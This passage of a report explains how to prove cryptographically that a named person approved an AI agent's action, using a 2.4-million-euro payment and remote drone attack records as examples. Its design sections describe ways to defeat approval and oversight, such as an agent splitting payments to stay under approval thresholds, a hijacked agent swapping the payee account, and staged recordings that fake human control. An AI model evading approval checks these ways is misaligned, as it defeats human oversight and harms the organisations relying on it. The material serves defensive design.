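# Proving with cryptography that a person authorised an AI action

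## What has to be proved, and the basic tools

Cryptographic proof of human authorisation is a family of methods for showing that a named person approved a particular action of an AI system, to someone who will not take the word of the organisation that runs it. Most of the components, such as digital signatures, time-stamps and records that expose later edits, predate today's AI by decades. The need to combine them is recent, because AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses the next step and calls other software to carry it out) can now send emails, change databases and start payments. An organisation may require a person to approve serious actions first, and someone will eventually ask whether that person did.

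Suppose a company's AI treasury agent proposes paying a supplier 2,400,000 euros. The finance director, Ana Ruiz, sees the proposal on her screen and approves it at 14:03:20. The payment leaves at 14:03:41. Six months later, an auditor doubts that Ana approved it. The company produces a line from its log with her user name, the word "approved" and the time, but the auditor can't treat this as independent evidence because the company wrote the log.

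Ana is the approver, the named person whose permission the action needs. The company is the operator, which runs the AI system and keeps its records. The executor is the system that carries out the action and can refuse if nobody presents a valid approval. Here it is the payment gateway between the agent and the bank. The auditor is a challenger, meaning anyone entitled to ask for proof, such as a court or a regulator. Some designs add a custodian, a party outside the operator that holds sealed or encrypted records. The approval record is everything kept about this approval: who gave it, for what, when, under what authority, and what the screen showed.

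None of these parties can be assumed honest. The company might have invented the approval after the payment went wrong. Ana might falsely deny approving the payment because the supplier turned out to be a fraud and her job is at stake. The auditor may have no right to see the company's other payments, so the company can't simply give her all its records.

### Eight claims in one sentence

The statement "Ana authorised this payment" contains at least seven claims, any of which can be false even if the others are true, and auditors usually want proof of an eighth.

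- A particular key signed the approval. (A key here is a secret number, and signing is a calculation with it.) This fails if the company has a log entry and no signature, or a signature that does not match.
- Ana controlled that key. Perhaps her assistant knew the PIN, or a company server held the key and signed for whoever had logged in as her.
- She had the authority. The board may have capped her approvals at two million euros the week before.
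- She approved this exact action. She might have agreed to 240,000 euros, or to the right sum for a different account, before the agent changed the details.
- She approved before it happened. Only 21 seconds separate the two events, and software that fills in a missing approval afterwards can easily write an earlier time.
- She saw accurate information. A screen can display the real supplier's name above a fraudster's account number.
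- The record is unchanged since that afternoon.
- No unapproved action is missing from the records. This one concerns the payments the auditor has not heard of, and she needs it if the company tells her that a person approves *every* large payment.

No method of proof can show whether the company should have paid the supplier. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, a paper on what a record of a decision must contain, separates four questions: whether the record has the required fields, whether the answers in them are specific enough to use, whether they are true, and whether the decision was right. Generic software checks can settle only the first, so a false record that someone has filled in properly passes all of them. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues who adjusted the timing and content of records, or falsified them.

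### Why the company's own log does not settle it

That afternoon, Ana could have read the proposal and pressed the button. Or the company's software could have written the same line into the log at the same second without anyone showing her anything. The auditor has only the log, which is identical in both cases, so any rule she applies to it must give the same answer for both. If that answer is "Ana approved", it is wrong in the second case.

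Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, turns this reasoning into a proof. The model assumes that the audited party writes its own records and can leave things out, while an independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it. A claim about an agent is judged supported, contradicted or undecidable. If only the audited party recorded an approval, no reliable rule can return "supported" for the claim that a person approved every action. The result depends on the model's assumptions, which are fairly ordinary, and Zhao did not test the method on a real deployment.

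Ana's log line is weak evidence for each of the eight claims. She didn't sign it. The company's program wrote her name, and the company also keeps the list of who may approve what. The description of the payment could come from the version she saw or from a later one. The time comes from the company's own clock, and the line doesn't record what her screen showed. An administrator can edit the file, and if a payment was never logged, the file shows no visible gap.

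A user name is especially weak evidence where agents use people's accounts. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*. Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) reports that 31% of the organisations in the survey said agents sometimes operate under a human user's identity, and 43% still relied on shared or generic service accounts. The exact percentages deserve some caution because a vendor, Aembit, commissioned the survey. At a company where agents use people's accounts, the treasury agent itself could have produced the record "a.ruiz approved".

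Records can be wrong even when nobody is dishonest. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the harness, the code that calls tools for a language model and records what happened. None of the sixteen agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. (Language models made this judgement from the source code, and the human check on their verdicts did not cover this property.) In 19 of 28 runs of an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used harness, the saved record looked complete but lacked some of the model's tool calls. When the model sent several calls at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

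Having the operator seal its own log doesn't help much either, because a seal can expose later edits but not entries that were false when written. Dai and colleagues added a cryptographic seal to another harness, then made the harness write false entries as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The seal passed verification in all 28 runs. These were coding tasks, not payments, but a seal on a payment log would have the same limitation.

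An auditor can still use the log to decide where to look, and it can more easily provide evidence against the company than for it. In Zhao's invented example, a firm claims that "a person approves every external email". The agent's chat window logged a confirmation for one email, and the mail gateway logged its delivery. But the authorisation server, a separate system that issues permissions, held no permission that covered the email. If that server's log is complete, this one email contradicts the claim. Supporting the claim would take far more evidence, because somebody would have to account for every email.

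Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events. The duties start in December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. But as Zhao points out, the article does not specify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them.

### Four tools

A **hash function** turns any piece of data into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, even the smallest change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. Garfinkel (2021) calls these values "digital fingerprints" in *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies*. The hash of an exact, standardised description of an action is its **action digest**. In the example, the company computes the action digest of the payment, and changing the amount from 2,400,000 euros to 2,400,001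 would produce an unrelated digest. Anyone can compute a hash, including a person who has just altered the record, so the digest helps the auditor only if she got the original from a source the company could not tamper with.

A **key pair** is two linked numbers, a private key and a public key, generated together. The owner keeps the private key secret but can publish the public key, because nobody has a practical way to compute the private key from it. Ana might keep her private key on a small device she carries, while the auditor has a copy of her public key.

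A **digital signature** is calculated from a piece of data and a private key. Anyone with the data, the signature and the public key can check that they match, and the check fails if a single digit has changed. At 14:03:20 Ana's device signs the action digest, and six months later the auditor runs the check on her own computer, needing only the files from the company. A signed statement like this, which the auditor can keep and show to others, is an approval receipt.

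Ana's signature is much better evidence than the log line, provided that the company did not control her private key. If a company server stored the key and used it whenever someone clicked under her account, the auditor still has to trust the company. Even if only Ana could use the key, her signature would not prove that she understood what she approved. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, separate two meanings of non-repudiation, the property that a party cannot credibly deny what it did. Proving that the holder of a private key produced a signature is reliably achievable, but proving that a human understood and intended a specific effect is, in their view, an open problem that more cryptography cannot solve. They see the gap as widest where a person approves a broad goal and the model works out the steps. The gap is smaller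 in Ana's case because she approved one payment, but her signature still cannot show that she read the account number.

A **commitment** is a short value that fixes a record without revealing it, like a sealed envelope whose contents the recipient cannot read and the sender can no longer change. The data that lets someone check the record against that value is called the opening. On the afternoon of the payment, the company could send a custodian a commitment to Ana's approval record. When the auditor arrives, the company gives her the record and its opening, and she checks them against the value that the custodian has held for six months. The company cannot swap in a better record at that point, but it could have committed to a false one at the start.

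### Matching evidence to claims

With eight claims and several tools, it is easy to overestimate what a tool can prove. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) guards against this by dividing each statement about a record into six parts: the event, the property the evidence supports, the mechanism that supports it, the assumptions, the limitation, and the threat the evidence is meant to meet. In its worked example, the event is a human analyst's approval of an AI agent's repair work. The property is only "evidence of a recorded approval". The mechanism is a signed approval record that refers to the previous record, with a hash stored outside the organisation. The assumptions are that the approver's key was valid, that the recording path was active, and that the role record and policy version are available. The limitation is that the record does not by itself establish that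 the approver had the authority, chose wisely or met a legal standard. The threat is that someone later denies the approval or alters the record.

Applying the exercise to Ana's 21 seconds shows why it is useful. Suppose the company sends its commitments to an outside time-stamping service in hourly batches. The 15:00 batch is then evidence that her approval record existed by 15:00, but not that it existed at 14:03:41, which is what the auditor asked about. The company needs either faster time-stamping or an executor that would have refused the payment without a valid approval.

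To measure missing records, Brömme proposes the ratio *C* = *M* / *N*, where *N* is the number of events that should have a record and *M* is the number that have a validated one. Suppose the bank lists 40 large payments for the month and the company can show valid approval records for 39. Then *C* is 39/40, or 0.975, and the auditor knows to ask about the remaining payment. If she takes *N* from the company's log, and the log also lacks that payment, she gets 39/39 and misses the gap. So *N* has to come from a source independent of the records being tested, and even a perfect score covers only the events that somebody expected.

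The model is a vocabulary, and Brömme presents no test of it. It has no rule yet for combining claims or for grading how strongly evidence supports one. As a way of keeping the eight claims apart it does well enough, and for Ana's payment it gives these pairings:

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What the evidence assumes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A particular key signed | Signature that fits the public key | The auditor has the right public key | Who used the key |
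| Ana controlled the key | Records of how she received and kept the signing device | Someone checked her identity; nobody copied the key | A borrowed device, or pressure on her |
| She had the authority | Her role and spending limit in force that day | The company did not rewrite them later | Whether the approval was legally sufficient |
| She approved this exact action | Signature on the action digest, compared with the bank's payment data | The description includes every detail that matters | What she understood |
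| She approved before it happened | Outside time-stamp earlier than the payment, or an executor that refuses unapproved payments | The outside clock is right; no payment can bypass the executor | The exact moment of approval |
| She saw accurate information | Copy of what the screen showed, compared with the supplier's real details | The copy matches the display | Whether she read it |
| The record is unchanged | Commitment held by a custodian | The custodian received it at the time and does not collude | Whether the record was true when sealed |
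| No unapproved action is missing | The bank's list of payments, matched against approval records | Every payment appears on the bank's list | Actions that no outsider records |

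## The first full design: records of attacks by remote weapons

Ana's auditor can ask the bank for its own list of payments, but someone investigating a drone strike often has nobody comparable to ask. The armed forces that fired hold the records and have military reasons to keep them secret. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in a given attack.

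Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed a way for a military to show outsiders that a human was in control without handing over its files. They wrote their paper, *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who want limits on military robots. Their design has most of what the payment example needed: named people with keys, a sealed record, an outside custodian and a procedure for challenges. They called it a "conceptual sketch", and it lacks detail in some important places.

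### Why the check comes after the attack

Gubrud and Altmann had in mind a treaty that bans weapons which choose and attack targets by themselves but still allows remotely controlled ones. However, the same drone can be either. If it already finds, tracks and ranks targets, and waits only for a person's "go", changing a software setting may be enough to make it autonomous. An inspector would have to prove that no such setting exists anywhere in the code, which Gubrud and Altmann thought virtually impossible and far too intrusive for states to accept. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, adds that even a clean inspection would prove little, because the owner could load a different version soon afterwards.

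Inspectors would therefore check whether a person had ordered each attack a drone made, rather than what the drone could do. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud (2014) argues that a treaty should likewise require accountable human control of every use of violent force. The drawback is that a hidden autonomous mode can go unnoticed until someone uses it.

The proposal exempts some defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles or shells faster than a person can react, provided a person supervises them. It also assumes that militarily potent autonomous weapons would need large test programmes, which a state would struggle to hide. That assumption looks less safe for small weapons. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, an essay on evidence from drones, points out that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home.

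### How the records work

A commander authorises each attack, and someone at a console selects the target and fires. Both are responsible for the attack, and one person may fill both roles. Gubrud and Altmann call the person at the console the operator. This report uses "controller" instead, because it already uses "operator" for the state, which runs the weapon and keeps the records. The custodian is a treaty body, similar to the organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons. It is also the challenger when it asks to see a record.

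The commander and the controller might each carry a physical key, without which the weapon would not work. Each key would hold an encrypted code that identifies its owner, and this code would go into the record. As the paper describes it, the key does not sign the order. Ana's signature fitted only one payment, but a code that only identifies a person could look the same in every record, so someone who had copied it from one record might be able to insert it into another.

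The console records the video and other data that the controller sees, the commands it receives, and a second video of the controller's hands and the controls. The state keeps a stretch of this data, starting just before the controller selects the target and including the order to fire, as the primary record of the attack.

The console is connected to a "glass box", a recorder whose hardware and software are public so that inspectors can check what it does. The glass box stores a hash of the primary record together with the time of the order to fire. Gubrud and Altmann call this pair a **use of force identifier**, and it works as a commitment to the record.

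A second glass box sits on the weapon. It detects when a missile is launched or a gun is fired, records the time, and stores a hash of the weapon's own data. Immediately after the attack, the console sends its identifier over the radio link, and the weapon's box stores a copy, which shows that this weapon was in contact with this console at the time. The two clocks must also show that the order came before the firing, since a later order could not have caused it.

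The identifier is sent after the shot, so the weapon can fire without it. The design therefore records attacks, but nothing in it except the keys helps block them. An executor that could not fire without a valid signed order would give stronger evidence, because the approval would have to come before the shot.

Inspectors from the treaty body visit periodically, check that the boxes work, and download the identifiers but no video. If someone later suspects an autonomous attack, the treaty body asks the state for the original record and checks that record against the hash it already holds.

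Gubrud and Altmann say that an intruder in the treaty body's database would find only "strings of gibberish". This is fair for the hashes, but each identifier also contains a time, so an intruder who could link identifiers to consoles would learn when and how often each console had fired. They also want the state to be able to reveal only selected details to an inquiry, but do not explain how. If one hash covers the whole record, blurring a single map coordinate would make the check fail, so a state that wants to hide parts of a record has to seal those parts separately from the start.

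### Altmann's later version

Altmann's 2024 article keeps this structure and fills in some of the procedure. The treaty body would choose attacks to examine at random or in response to a specific doubt. (Gubrud had already suggested a quota of random checks in 2014.) Doubt could arise if a reaction seems too fast for a person, or if a swarm splits into so many independent groups that the state would need an unrealistic number of controllers.

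The treaty body would ask for the data only when they no longer mattered to the fighting. Altmann expects a delay of months, though probably not much more than a year. He rejects live monitoring because it could impede military action and let an enemy obtain useful information.

Some weapons destroy themselves when they attack, which would also destroy the glass box. Altmann proposes that such a weapon send its data to the control station just before the attack, and that the station compute and store both hashes. This saves the evidence but loses much of the benefit of having two boxes, because everything is then at one site under the state's control. The weakness could affect many attacks. Kallenborn reports that Ukraine and Russia have both built and fielded more than a million drones, expecting to lose many of them. Altmann says the rules for self-destructing weapons still need to be worked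 out.

### One attack, with times

Suppose that on 3 March a drone destroys a truck carrying a rocket launcher. Sergeant Lind is the controller and Major Osei the commander.

| Time | Event | What the boxes or the treaty body then hold |
|---|---|---|
| 10:41:30 | The truck appears on Lind's screen | Nothing yet; the primary record starts here |
| 10:41:58 | Lind selects the truck | Nothing yet |
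| 10:42:07.2 | Lind gives the order to fire | Console box: time of the order |
| 10:42:07.9 | The missile leaves the drone | Drone's box: time of launch and a hash of the drone's data |
| 10:42:10 | The primary record ends | Console box: the complete identifier |
| 10:42:11 | The identifier reaches the drone | Drone's box: a copy of the identifier |
| 14 April | Inspectors visit | Treaty body: the contents of both boxes |
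| 2 December | The treaty body requests the record | Treaty body: the original data, if the state complies |

The request follows a witness's complaint that the drone fired the instant the truck appeared. The state hands over the record, and its hash matches. The video shows the truck on Lind's screen for 37 seconds before she gave the order, and the order came 0.7 seconds before the launch. This is good evidence against the witness's account.

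The record's reliability depends partly on the boxes. The treaty body has held the hash since 14 April, so the state cannot have changed the record after that date. For the six weeks before that, only the glass box protected the record. If the state had secretly opened the box during that time, it could have replaced both the record and the hash. Altmann also describes remote downloads over a secure channel, which would shorten this period considerably.

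The 0.7-second gap is accurate only if the clocks agree. If the drone's clock ran one second slow, its box would put the launch at 10:42:06.9, before the order, and an honest state would look guilty. If the clock ran one second fast, an autonomous launch half a second before the order would appear to follow it. Neither the 2013 paper nor the 2024 article sets a margin for clock error.

The record doesn't prove that Lind herself gave the command. It contains her key's code and shows a pair of hands, but somebody else could have been using the key, as in any scheme that relies on one. Gubrud and Altmann admit that proving a command "was the action of a particular person is difficult". They claim only that the evidence trail is difficult to forge or tamper with.

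### Trying to cheat

Suppose the drone fired by itself and the state wanted to pretend that Lind gave the order. The state could stage the recording by having her act along. The software would signal that it was about to fire, Lind would press a button connected to nothing, and the missile would leave a second later. This would be easier than using film from another time. If the boxes were working properly, the state could not film her the next day, because the identifier needs a hash of the finished recording within seconds. An old film would not work well either, because the picture on her screen would have to agree with the data that the drone's box had sealed separately. The staged recording would show real hands, keys and times, and the hash would confirm that nobody had altered it, just as records that were false from the start passed the seal's check in Dai and colleagues' experiments.

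**A live link while software chooses the target.** In this case the button works, but the software has already picked the truck and Lind has two seconds to confirm. The identifier on the drone proves only that the link was live. The video of the screen is more useful because it shows how long she had and what she did. Under Gubrud and Altmann's standard, the commander must have enough information to distinguish combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment. If several targets are possible, the treaty may require one unmistakable action to select a target and another to fire. An inquiry could check the recording against that standard and catch a careless confirmation, but it might still miss the forty other vehicles that the software had discarded before it showed Lind this one.

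The problem grows when more machines are involved. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes networks in which one machine spots a possible target, another validates it and a third attacks. These roles can change with the circumstances. The 2013 design puts boxes only on the console and the weapon, so a computer between them could make the decisive choice without leaving a sealed record of it.

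Every remotely operated weapon is supposed to be on the treaty body's register. A drone that is not on it has no glass box and produces no identifier, so its attacks leave no gap in the database. The same problem affects the last of the eight claims about Ana's payment, that no unapproved action is missing from the record. For registered weapons, the second box can help by counting shots independently of the console, but only if it senses the firing itself. The paper also allows the box to rely on a signal from the weapon, which the state's software could withhold.

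The treaty body needs other sources of information about unregistered drones. Altmann suggests inspecting bases, observing manoeuvres, collecting witness accounts and searching the internet. Even with a reliable report of a strike, investigators would have to show whose drone it was before they could use the absence of an identifier as evidence.

If a state refuses to produce a record, the treaty body can't reconstruct the video from its hash, so it knows little more than that there was an attack and a sealed file. Altmann expects states to hand over the data to demonstrate their compliance, though he says it is unknown whether they will also show original records to the world or to their own publics. But a state with one incriminating record among hundreds would do best to hand over all the others and report that a shell had hit the server holding that one. The 2013 paper provides for consultations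 and inquiries, but it has no rule that treats a missing record as a violation and no provision for keeping a copy outside the state's control. Without at least one of these, the scheme works best for states that have no violations to conceal.

### Evidence from wreckage and from code

The main attraction of Kallenborn's alternative is that investigators can examine a crashed drone without its owner's consent. They would collect downed drones and look at their flight logs, images, video and components. If a drone has no means of receiving remote commands, that is strong evidence that it operated autonomously. Sensors that observe the fighting could also detect reactions too fast for a human. Large numbers of drones flying together also suggest autonomy, though Kallenborn notes that a swarm following a pre-programmed GPS route can look similar, and arms controllers are not very concerned about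 such swarms.

This could catch an unregistered weapon, or one from a state that refuses to open its records. It helps much less with Lind's drone, which has a radio and probably a capable computer, so it could have fired on a person's command or on its own. A drone may also destroy itself or encrypt its data, and military drones are harder to analyse than commercial ones because investigators have no reference copies of their software. Kallenborn presents forensics as one source of clues to combine with others, such as intercepted orders and published military doctrine.

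In *AI Verification*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Mittelsteadt (2021) returns to inspecting the weapon beforehand, an option that Gubrud and Altmann had dismissed. He argues that inspectors do not need to read all the code, because the state could open only the subsystems that matter, which he calls verification zones. In an armed drone, this is the part that releases weapons. Inspectors assume that everything left closed contains AI, then trace where the firing instructions can come from. They cannot rule out AI control if an instruction can come from a closed part, but they can if every firing instruction has to pass a short, readable checkpoint that accepts it only from a human source. The checkpoint could still let a navigation AI send coordinates.

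Inspectors would hash the code they had approved and compare it at the next visit to detect later changes. Mittelsteadt also imagines a device that periodically hashes the code and broadcasts the result. Either method partly answers Altmann's objection that a state could load a new version after the inspection. But a state might give the device a copy of the approved code while the drone ran something else, and legitimate updates would also change the hash. Mittelsteadt accepts that a determined state could deceive inspectors, and that many existing weapons are too interconnected to divide up in this way.

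Of the three approaches, only his could expose a hidden autonomous mode before anyone used it. But even a perfect checkpoint would not show what happened at 10:42 on 3 March, and only the attack record provides evidence of whether Lind or someone else gave the order and what was on the screen.

Kallenborn treats the absence of a specialised AI chip as strong evidence that a drone lacks autonomous capabilities, but Mittelsteadt warns that ordinary processors may be enough to make small drones autonomous. His caution seems right for the cheap drones that investigators are most likely to recover.

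### Where the design and the talks stand

Altmann's 2024 article describes no working prototype. He writes that the concept still needs research, development and testing, including a systematic study of the possibilities for cheating. He sees the main problem as political will rather than technology. Armed forces already routinely record their remote attacks, the hashing software exists, and he considers the extra cost negligible compared with that of the weapons.

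The obvious place to agree on such a scheme is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 member states take decisions by consensus. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. Its December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for states to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that may break the laws of war. It contained no duty to record attacks and no provision for outside verification.

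The July 2026 draft came a little closer. One paragraph required the operation of these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Traceability falls short of a sealed record in a glass box, but negotiators could have built on it. The group adopted its final report on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped all four requirements, and blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text. Both countries prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

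The group's chair presented the result to a preparatory meeting the following week. According to the automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, his summary covered human control, risk reduction, and responsibility and accountability, but did not mention attack records or outside checks. At the same meeting, Russia said that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes, which would be hard to reconcile with a common standard for glass boxes.

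A record of Lind's order also can't settle whether her drone is an autonomous weapon under the adopted text, which defines such a weapon by what it is "capable of" doing without human intervention, as EJIL: Talk! explains. The record shows that a person controlled one attack, but doesn't show whether the drone could have attacked without her. It is more relevant to the part of the text that requires human judgement and control.

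The Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Member states gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

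Altmann suggests that, before any treaty exists, states could deposit the hashes of their attack records with an intermediary they trust, as a confidence-building measure. If another country then accused one of them of an autonomous strike, the accused state could release its recording, and the intermediary could confirm that it matched the hash deposited at the time. Nobody could force a state to take part or to release a damaging record, but an innocent state could offer stronger evidence than its own word.

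## Binding an approval to one exact action

Gubrud and Altmann's drone stored a code that identified a person, but the code could be the same for every attack, and the drone could fire before any sealed record existed. A payment system can improve on both points if the approver signs a description of one payment and the executor does not pay until it has checked her signature.

*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) specifies such a system, the EMILIA Protocol, for the company of the same name. The text is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Its worked example is a payment of 2.4 million dollars, so Ana's payment fits its fields almost unchanged.

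### Writing the payment in a standard form

AI agents usually pass requests to other software as JSON, a text format made of named fields and values. Two programs can write the same payment differently:

```
{"payee": "Supplier X", "amount": "2400000.00"}
{"amount":"2400000.00","payee":"Supplier X"}
```

The two lines describe the same payment, but their field order and spacing differ, so their hashes are unrelated. The specification RFC 8785 defines a standard form for JSON. It sorts the fields, removes the spaces between them and allows only one way of writing each number or character. The company and the payment gateway can then each convert the payment to this form, hash the result and get the same action digest.

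Schrock's description of a payment gives its type, the target system and payment number, the amount, currency and account, the agent that proposed it, the policy that applies and the time of the request. The company may replace the account number with a salted hash, provided the gateway can recompute it. A salted hash is computed from the number and a random value, so that outsiders can't find the number by guessing.

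Some inputs remain ambiguous. Suppose a description contains the field "account" twice, with different numbers. One program may keep the first and another the last, so Ana's screen could show one account while the gateway pays the other. Many programs also change large numbers, storing 9007199254740993 as 9007199254740992. Schrock therefore requires software to reject repeated fields, malformed characters, very deep nesting, whole numbers too large to store exactly, and fractions. An amount with cents has to be text in quotation marks, as in the two lines above.

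The standard form can't show that "2400000" and "2400000.00" are the same amount. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling what agents execute, sets the stricter goal that any two proposals with the same effect should have the same description. If a company falls short of that goal, its gateway will sometimes refuse a payment that Ana did approve, which is inconvenient but safe. Leaving out an important detail is worse, because if the description names the supplier but not the account, the digest stays the same whichever account receives the money.

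### What Ana signs

If Ana signed only the action digest, someone could resubmit the same payment tomorrow and her signature would still be valid. Schrock therefore puts the digest into a larger record, the authorisation context, and Ana's device signs the hash of that record.

| Field | In Ana's case | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Action hash | The digest of this payment | Using her signature for another payment |
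| Policy name and policy hash | The company's rules for large payments, in one exact version | Applying her signature under different rules |
| Initiator | The treasury agent | An agent that approves its own proposal |
| Approver, position and number required | Ana's identifier, approver 1 of 1 | Paying with too few approvals |
| Audience | The payment gateway's address | Presenting the approval to a different executor |
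| Nonce | A random number, new for each signature | Using one signature twice |
| Authorisation instance | A random number for this attempt, registered by the gateway | Combining signatures from separate attempts |
| Issue and expiry times | 14:02:50 and 14:17:50 | Saving an approval for later |
| Previous receipt hash | The hash of the latest receipt in the log | Removing or changing earlier receipts unnoticed |
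| Display hash (optional) | The hash of what her screen was supposed to show | A mismatch between display and payment |

The authorisation instance matters most when a policy requires several approvers. Suppose two directors must approve the payment. Ana signs, the other director refuses, and the company abandons the attempt. Ten minutes later a third director signs a fresh request for the same payment. Without a number that ties each signature to its attempt, the company could combine Ana's signature with the third director's and claim that two people had agreed.

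An agent is not allowed to approve an action it proposed, and each approver counts only once. These rules can't stop two directors from colluding, or one person from using two registered identities.

The context can also include the agent's reason for asking, in up to 280 characters. An attacker who has manipulated the agent could write this text, so Ana's software must label it as an unverified claim, and the company may not relax its rules because of it.

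### Check, mark as used, then pay

Ana signs at 14:03:20. Before the money leaves at 14:03:41, the gateway should do the following:

1. Convert the payment it is about to send into the standard form and hash it.
2. Compare the result with the digest in the context.
3. Check Ana's signature on the context, using her public key.
4. Check that the policy version, audience and authorisation instance are right and that the approval has not expired.
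5. Mark the approval as used.
6. Send the payment.

If the gateway paid before marking the approval as used and crashed between the two steps, it could pay again after restarting. If it marks the approval first, a crash between the steps leaves a used approval and no payment. Before asking Ana for another approval, staff must then check with the bank whether the money left.

The gateway must also check that the approval is unused and mark it as used in one indivisible step. Otherwise two copies of the gateway could check at the same moment, both find it unused, and both pay.

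A one-time number can't prevent every duplicate. If Ana's connection drops as she confirms and the software retries, it might create two approvals with different numbers from her one decision. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) proposes keeping a lasting record for each combination of action and confirmation, so that when the software retries, it finds the existing record instead of creating a new one.

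Sometimes the gateway can't complete a check, perhaps because the policy server is down. Schrock defines a separate result for such cases, "indeterminate", which the gateway must not treat as a pass.

*Provable Authority* (2026) also binds approval to an exact digest, but requires the approver to have independent authority over the transaction. The gateway should therefore refuse a payment above Ana's limit, even if her signature is valid.

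According to *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), Microsoft's design for its Agent Governance Toolkit takes similar steps. It hashes the action in the RFC 8785 form, accepts each approval only once and refuses to act when a check fails. It also does not count a language model's output as human approval.

### If the payee changes after approval

Suppose at 14:03:30 someone who has taken over the agent replaces the supplier's account number with a fraudster's. If they change only the payment, the gateway's digest no longer matches the one in the context, and the gateway rejects the payment. If they also put the new digest into the context, the digests match, but Ana's signature is no longer valid because it covers the whole context. They would need her key or have to get her to sign again.

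This works only if the gateway hashes the exact payment it will send. A badly built gateway might hash the agent's description and then take the account number from another file. Or the description might contain a supplier number, which the gateway uses to look up the account just before sending the payment. The fraudster could then change the account number in the supplier database, and every check would still pass.

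The checks would also pass if the fraudster changed the account before 14:03:20 while Ana's screen still showed the old one. A later section covers evidence of what the screen showed.

If only payments above 100,000 euros need approval, an agent could also avoid the approval step by splitting the 2.4 million into thirty payments of 80,000. *Approve What, Exactly?* calls this attack "threshold splitting". To catch it, the gateway has to add up related payments as well as check each one.

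### The receipt and what it proves

After the payment, the EMILIA software assembles what Schrock calls a trust receipt. It contains the description of the payment, the signed context, a statement that the approval was used at 14:03:41, evidence linking Ana's identifier to her key, and proof that the receipt is in a log. The auditor can check the receipt offline if she already has public keys she trusts for the log and for the company's list of approvers. She recomputes both hashes, verifies the signatures and the log proof, and checks that the agent was not an approver and that the times fall within the approval's validity period.

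Refusals also produce signed records. Once Ana has refused, nobody can reopen that attempt, though the company could start a new one.

The receipt is weaker evidence that the payment came after the approval, because the time 14:03:41 still comes from the company's own software. *CATP* (2026), a related design for authorising agents on a local machine, has the same limitation. Its signed receipt cannot independently prove the order in which the host acted, or that the host was honest.

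The auditor needs to know where the check took place. In Schrock's strongest arrangement, the system that makes the payment also checks the approval, so nobody can bypass the check without controlling that system. In the middle arrangement, separate software checks requests before they reach that system, and a company that controls the code can bypass it. In the weakest, the company produces receipts, but nothing stops a payment without one. Schrock says the most common overclaim in this field is confusing a proven protocol with a deployment that nobody can bypass.

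Many record formats for AI agents leave an empty field for human approval. *Binding Named-Human Authorization Evidence into Agent-Action Records* (Schrock, 2026) proposes rules for filling it. The field must contain the approver's signature or the hash of a signed approval; a note that "a human approved" doesn't count as evidence. The approval must be for the same action as the record, so a genuine approval for a different payment makes the link between the two invalid. If the approval is missing, an auditor whose rules require one must treat the evidence as insufficient.

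### What the formal models check

A formal model is a simplified mathematical description of a system. Software can analyse it for sequences of events that break a rule, such as two payments on one approval. Schrock uses three modelling tools, TLA+, Alloy and Tamarin, to check rules including these:

- Each approval attempt ends at most once, in use, refusal or expiry, and nothing can reopen it.
- A signature counts only for the context that Ana signed.
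- Nobody approves their own proposal or fills two of the required places.
- No payment in the model goes ahead without the full sequence of steps.

Schrock reports that ten properties hold in a Tamarin model that combines two approvals, withdrawal of authority, single use and execution. Two deliberately weakened versions failed. Tamarin found a way to use the same receipt twice when the single-use step was removed, and a way to rely on an outdated registry of authorised approvers when the exact registry check was removed. These failures suggest that the model can detect the attacks it is supposed to rule out.

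The models treat signatures as unbreakable. They don't cover arithmetic on amounts, clock accuracy, collusion between approvers, or whether the bank delivers the money exactly once. The TLA+ and Alloy models also leave out the signing device's link to the context, the directory of approvers' keys, and the log.

A proof about the model doesn't show that the software follows it. The project's three programs for checking receipts are written in different programming languages but come from the same code repository. A separately written program passed 164 test cases in July 2026, before the project enlarged the set. Only one program implements the newer check that a gateway makes before paying, and its 27 test cases come from the same project. The project's own software does not yet implement three of the draft's requirements, including the label that shows auditors which of the three arrangements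 a company uses.

### From a named human to an enrolled key

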